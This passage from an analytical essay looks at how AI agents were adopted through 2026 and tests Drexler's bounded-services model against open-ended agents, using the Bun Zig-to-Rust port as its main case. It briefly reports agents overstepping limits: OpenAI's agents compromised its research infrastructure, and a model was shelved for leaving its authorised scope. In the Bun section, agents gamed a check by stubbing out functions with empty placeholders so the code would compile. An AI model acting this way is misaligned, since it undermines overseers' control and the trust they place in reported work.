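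In medicine and law, mistakes can be serious and review is slow. Anthropic noted that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort, which could make people slower to trust it. A doctor who has to repeat a diagnosis to check it saves no time. Lawyers still found uses for agents. Contracts processed per legal employee at Anthropic rose 3.1 times between December 2025 and May 2026, Financial Express reported, and legal occupations were among the fastest-growing groups of Claude Code users outside software. But lawyers were still involved in processing those contracts, and an AI company's lawyers probably have easier access to agents than lawyers elsewhere.

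The order across these fields matches how hard the work is to check a little better than how much harm a failure could do. A mistake in a live web application can be expensive, yet agents changed such applications with more autonomy than they had when fetching medical records. Automatic tests and the ability to restore the previous version probably explain the difference.

### Price, law and fear of disaster

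Gwern listed regulation and fear of rare disasters among the things that could slow agents down, but paid less attention to their running costs. In the McKinsey survey, one respondent in five said operating costs were limiting their organisation's use of AI. In August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than 600 dollars of computing a day at the prices outsiders pay, which is more than many employees earn in a day. Including this cost in the earlier break-even formula raises the success rate an agent needs, especially for work that cheap labour does well.

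The effects of law and liability are harder to assess because they lead to the same behaviour as caution. If a hospital has a doctor sign off every prescription, it may be because the law requires it, because the hospital fears a lawsuit, or because the agent makes too many mistakes. Only a case where agents clearly outperformed doctors and doctors still signed off would separate these explanations. Airline pilots and autopilots are arguably a similar case. Anthropic advised governments against requiring people to approve every action because it would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so this advice serves its interests, but it also fits the company's evidence that experienced users monitor agents instead of approving each action. Such a law would keep experienced users approving every action, as beginners do.

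Fear of disaster had its clearest effect inside the laboratories. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that hosts its training runs. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August it restricted GPT-6 Astra further because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities, and computing power for research on models of that class fell by another 59 percent within a week. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

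The restrictions slowed particular models much more than they slowed the use of agents. When OpenAI limited work on Astra in August, its researchers moved to other models and made up about 85 percent of the lost computing. That month, OpenAI's agents reached 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of the year, so customers waited three months at most for a replacement for the shelved version.

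## Whether the agents that arrived are bounded services or open-ended agents

By the middle of 2026, agents at the largest AI companies worked more hours than the staff. That fits Drexler's forecast of bounded services, many of which take actions. It also fits the early stage of the change Ngo expected, in which a single system with open-ended goals eventually overtakes the services. Telling the two apart requires looking at when particular systems stop, what they remember and who tells them what to do.

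### Four tests

In a February 2023 essay, Drexler contrasted agents that have open-ended goals with AI systems that people give bounded tasks, each with a limit on time and budget. The tests below are based on this contrast, and an outsider can apply them to a developer's description of a system.

| Test | What to look for | Typical of a bounded service | Typical of an open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
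| End point | A condition, fixed before the work starts, that stops the program | "Stop when every test passes" | None |
| Goal | Who wrote the instruction, and how broad it is | A person sets each job | A person sets one broad goal, or the system picks its next job |
| Memory | What the system still has when the next job begins | Nothing, or files that people chose to keep | Its aims and a record of past work |
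| Models | How many separately trained models do the work | One or many | One or many |

The number of models does not distinguish services from open-ended agents, but it is relevant to Shah's other disagreement with Drexler, over whether AI would be modular or integrated. Drexler also separated these questions in his 2023 essay, where he wrote that dividing labour does not imply dividing competence, since one large and very capable model could fill every role.

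The answers also depend on what counts as the system. A single agent may finish its job in minutes while the project around it runs for weeks, so both the agent and the project need testing.

### Sixty-four Claudes and one engineer

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and his team kept finding crashes and leaks caused by mistakes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

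Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the result down as a guide. Other agents recorded how long each piece of data should stay in memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner set the agents to work on all 1,448. He ran about 50 workflows, each a loop that took jobs from a list. In a typical loop, one Claude did the job, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. At the peak, four workflows of 16 agents ran at once.

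None of the translated code worked at first. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked on Bun's existing tests, cutting the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new code when every test passed on all six platforms. He put the cost at about $165,000 at public prices and guessed that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

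Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased Anthropic model, so he had a reason to tell the story favourably. But the software developer Simon Willison (2026) provided some outside confirmation when he searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including parts of Bun.

By these tests, the port was a bounded service. It had a fixed end point, and a person set the goal. Each agent had a smaller job, such as one file or one batch of errors, and the plan passed from one workflow to the next in written guides. Nothing in Sumner's account suggests that any agent had aims beyond the port.

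The port also took three engineers a year, or roughly 6,000 hours, several hundred times the 16 hours that METR gave as its lower bound for a single agent. The two figures measure different things, because METR's agents work without help, but they show that a job can be very long without being open-ended.

Another part of Bun's development has no end date. Since the merge, the team has continuously run a fuzzer, a program that feeds Bun strange inputs to find ones that break it. The fuzzer passes each bug to Claude, which proposes a repair for a person to review. About 100 billion runs have led to around 15 proposed repairs. The service has a narrow purpose and each repair is a bounded job, so running indefinitely does not make a system an open-ended agent either.

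### A research agent

Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) describes Biomni, a system from a group at Stanford, as a language model that directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Some of the packages contain other AI models. Biomni is closer than the Bun port to Drexler's 2019 picture, because much of its ability comes from parts that specialists built separately. Drexler does not say when a job ends or what the system remembers afterwards, so his description is evidence about modularity more than about goals.

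The same essay mentions NovelSeek, a group of agents from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that develops training methods and network designs for particular scientific tasks. NovelSeek does the kind of automated AI research that Drexler's model relies on, and people still chose its tasks.

### Agents that keep running

Users could give Auto-GPT broad goals in 2023. But the evidence of agents that keep running, remember, and work while their owners are away dates from early 2026, and it is much thinner than the evidence of bounded agents.

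*OpenClaw* gave its name to a type of agent often called a "Claw". According to *The Agent Revolution* (2026), an unofficial write-up of a talk published in March, a Claw keeps looping without constant supervision, runs in its own isolated computing environment, and has a fuller memory than ordinary agents. In February, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) discussed Moltbook, a website that AI agents read and write, in *Import AI 443*. He called it a giant shared scratchpad and asked whether agents might use it to coordinate on a large scale or to influence newcomers that arrived with no memory. He did not report that either had happened.

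Moltbook complicates the memory test because an agent that remembers nothing can still pick up another agent's aims from a shared page. The guides in the Bun port worked similarly, but Sumner read them himself and knew what they were for.

| System | End point | Who set the goal | Memory between jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Claude in the Bun port | One file or batch of errors | The workflow, under Sumner's direction | Shared files only |
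| The whole Bun port | Every test passes | Sumner | Guides, error lists and the code |
| Bun's fuzzing service | One for each bug, none overall | The Bun team | Not described |
| Claw agents | None required | The owner | Yes |

A Claw persists like an open-ended agent, and becomes one if its owner gives it a broad goal. Neither source measured how often owners did this or what their agents achieved. So by early 2026, 39 months after ChatGPT's release, people were running persistent agents, but there is no good evidence that such agents could pursue a broad goal well for months.

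### Drexler's second look

Drexler reviewed his report section by section in 2023, after GPT-4 had appeared. He thought its abstract model still fitted the facts quite well, although the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated. He had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, one general model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code, and developers adapted it to each job with further training or a suitable prompt. He concluded that general ability makes it easier to fill specialised roles.

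Drexler also accepted that language models had shown how much ability could fit into one system. He thought this seriously weakened his argument that open-ended agents would be hard to build, but did not settle the matter. He added that general agents might be easier to build than people had thought, and that someone would probably develop them. His expectation of a delay now depends mostly on weak demand. The only new support he offered for weak demand was that he knew of no persuasive argument for building powerful unified agents.

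Another of his 2023 expectations makes the forecast harder to check. He thought the most versatile services would interpret what people want, coordinate other models and come to work much like well-behaved general agents. From the outside, such a service could look just like the agent he expected to arrive late. To tell them apart, an observer would have to know how the system stored its goals and who could change them.

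In January 2026, *Import AI 441* (Clark 2026) credited Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of services and not as one independent agent. Drexler has kept to this model. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of two years of essays, compares a large AI project to a space programme, in which planners propose alternatives, decision makers choose one, separate units carry out limited tasks on a budget, and monitors report problems. Sumner ran the Bun port in much this way. But the essay does not measure how common such arrangements are, and Drexler described his purpose as preparing for possibilities, not predicting them. His later writing therefore adds no date for the arrival of open-ended agents.

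### One model in every role

The record can also be read as supporting Drexler's critics. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum more than four years after the report, argued that Drexler had missed foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. In its hypothetical example, automating 100 tasks separately at $1 trillion each costs $100 trillion, while building a general model for $999 billion and adapting it to each task for $1 billion costs about $1.1 trillion in total. Because most of the expense comes before the first task, automation could spread very quickly once the general model exists, and only a few companies could afford to supply that model.

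This reading is largely right about modularity. Shah expected integrated systems to overtake structured ones, and the same Claude model wrote, reviewed and repaired the code in the Bun port. Predicting text also turned out to cover both organic chemistry and ancient Greek, which Drexler had doubted could be parts of a single task.

As the forum post predicted, using one model also means that faults in the original can appear in everything descended from it. The Rust version of Bun had 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. The reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code and may have shared its blind spots. Human reviewers might have missed these faults too, so the regressions are only weak evidence of shared blind spots. Drexler's plan for keeping AI systems honest relies on diverse models checking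 each other.

But Ngo expected a unified system with open-ended goals, and sharing a model does not make many agents into one. About two minutes into the translation of all the files, one Claude ran a command that set aside unsaved changes, another ran one that restored them, and a third discarded changes altogether. They undid each other's work because none had information about what the others were doing. By 2026 the result was integrated models doing bounded tasks, the combination Shah had considered reasonable in 2019. The strongest reply for Ngo's side is that this is close to his forecast, since the model that translates a file could be given a broad goal and a memory tomorrow. That is a good reason to expect more Claws, but it doesn't show that they work.

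### Specialists, generalists and the cost of combining them

Drexler (2025) gave an economic argument for specialists. The cost of training a model grows with its size (the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in the network) multiplied by the amount of text it learns from. Developers get the best results by increasing both together, so

training cost ∝ N × N = N², where N is the number of parameters.

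The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters would therefore be enough for (500/50)² = 100 models with 50 billion each. Together these would have ten times as many parameters as the large one, and each would be cheaper to run.

This calculation assumes that a smaller model trained on its own can do a specialist's job. The forum post assumes instead that every specialist first needs the general knowledge of a large model. Both predict that developers will produce smaller versions for routine work, because large models are expensive to run. Specialists were still common outside language in 2025. Drexler noted that the strongest models for speech recognition and robot control were tiny compared with the best language models. His wider claim, that companies were quickly adopting systems of many cooperating models, relied on an AI-written summary that he had not checked, and he told readers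 not to cite its figures.

Other work favouring specialists is also mostly argument. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), a position paper, argues that no single model can be best at every task, and compares a general model to a family doctor attempting brain surgery. But customers will stay with a general model that isn't the best at a task if finding and connecting a specialist is not worth the trouble.

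Ngo had this trouble in mind when he objected that weak services are hard to combine. In 2025 Drexler partly agreed, writing that the difficulty of coordination had held specialised models back. He expected coordination to become easier as AI systems learned to do it. *Going Headless* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about companies that sell AI products for accounting, law and health care. Customers used to buy complete packages because it cost more to connect separate components, match their data formats and handle their errors. A general agent can now do the connecting, so the components become worth buying separately, except where the customer needs a professional's signature or a record that will satisfy a regulator. The companies that own the general agents may also absorb the specialists' functions, which is closer to Shah's forecast than to Drexler's. Neither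 Drexler nor Hydari and Muzaffar measured how much easier coordination has become.

If it has fallen because strong general models do the connecting, Ngo was right about what combining services requires. Clark quoted the start-up Noeri's claim that a small model directing other models and tools can outperform the leading models at a fraction of the cost, which suggests Ngo was wrong. But Noeri was describing its own research, and a small coordinator may still depend on strong models to do the work.

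The Bun port does not test Ngo's claim about weak services, because every part of it was a strong general model with a small job. Even so, combining the parts took a lot of effort, with three agents checking or correcting the work of each agent that did a job. The work was also unusually easy to divide, since the Zig code already contained the design and the tests showed whether each piece behaved correctly. Ngo's example was writing an essay, which has no such design to start from.

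Ngo expected the coordinator of the services to resemble an open-ended agent, but in the Bun port the coordinator was a person, Sumner. He decided to translate everything at once and watched the workflows for most of the 11 days. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders, and he noticed and changed their instructions. A test of Ngo's claim would put an agent in Sumner's place, first on a similar port and then on a project with no existing design to copy. If the agent finished both and stopped, Ngo would be right that combining services takes a capable generalist, but wrong that the generalist needs open-ended goals.
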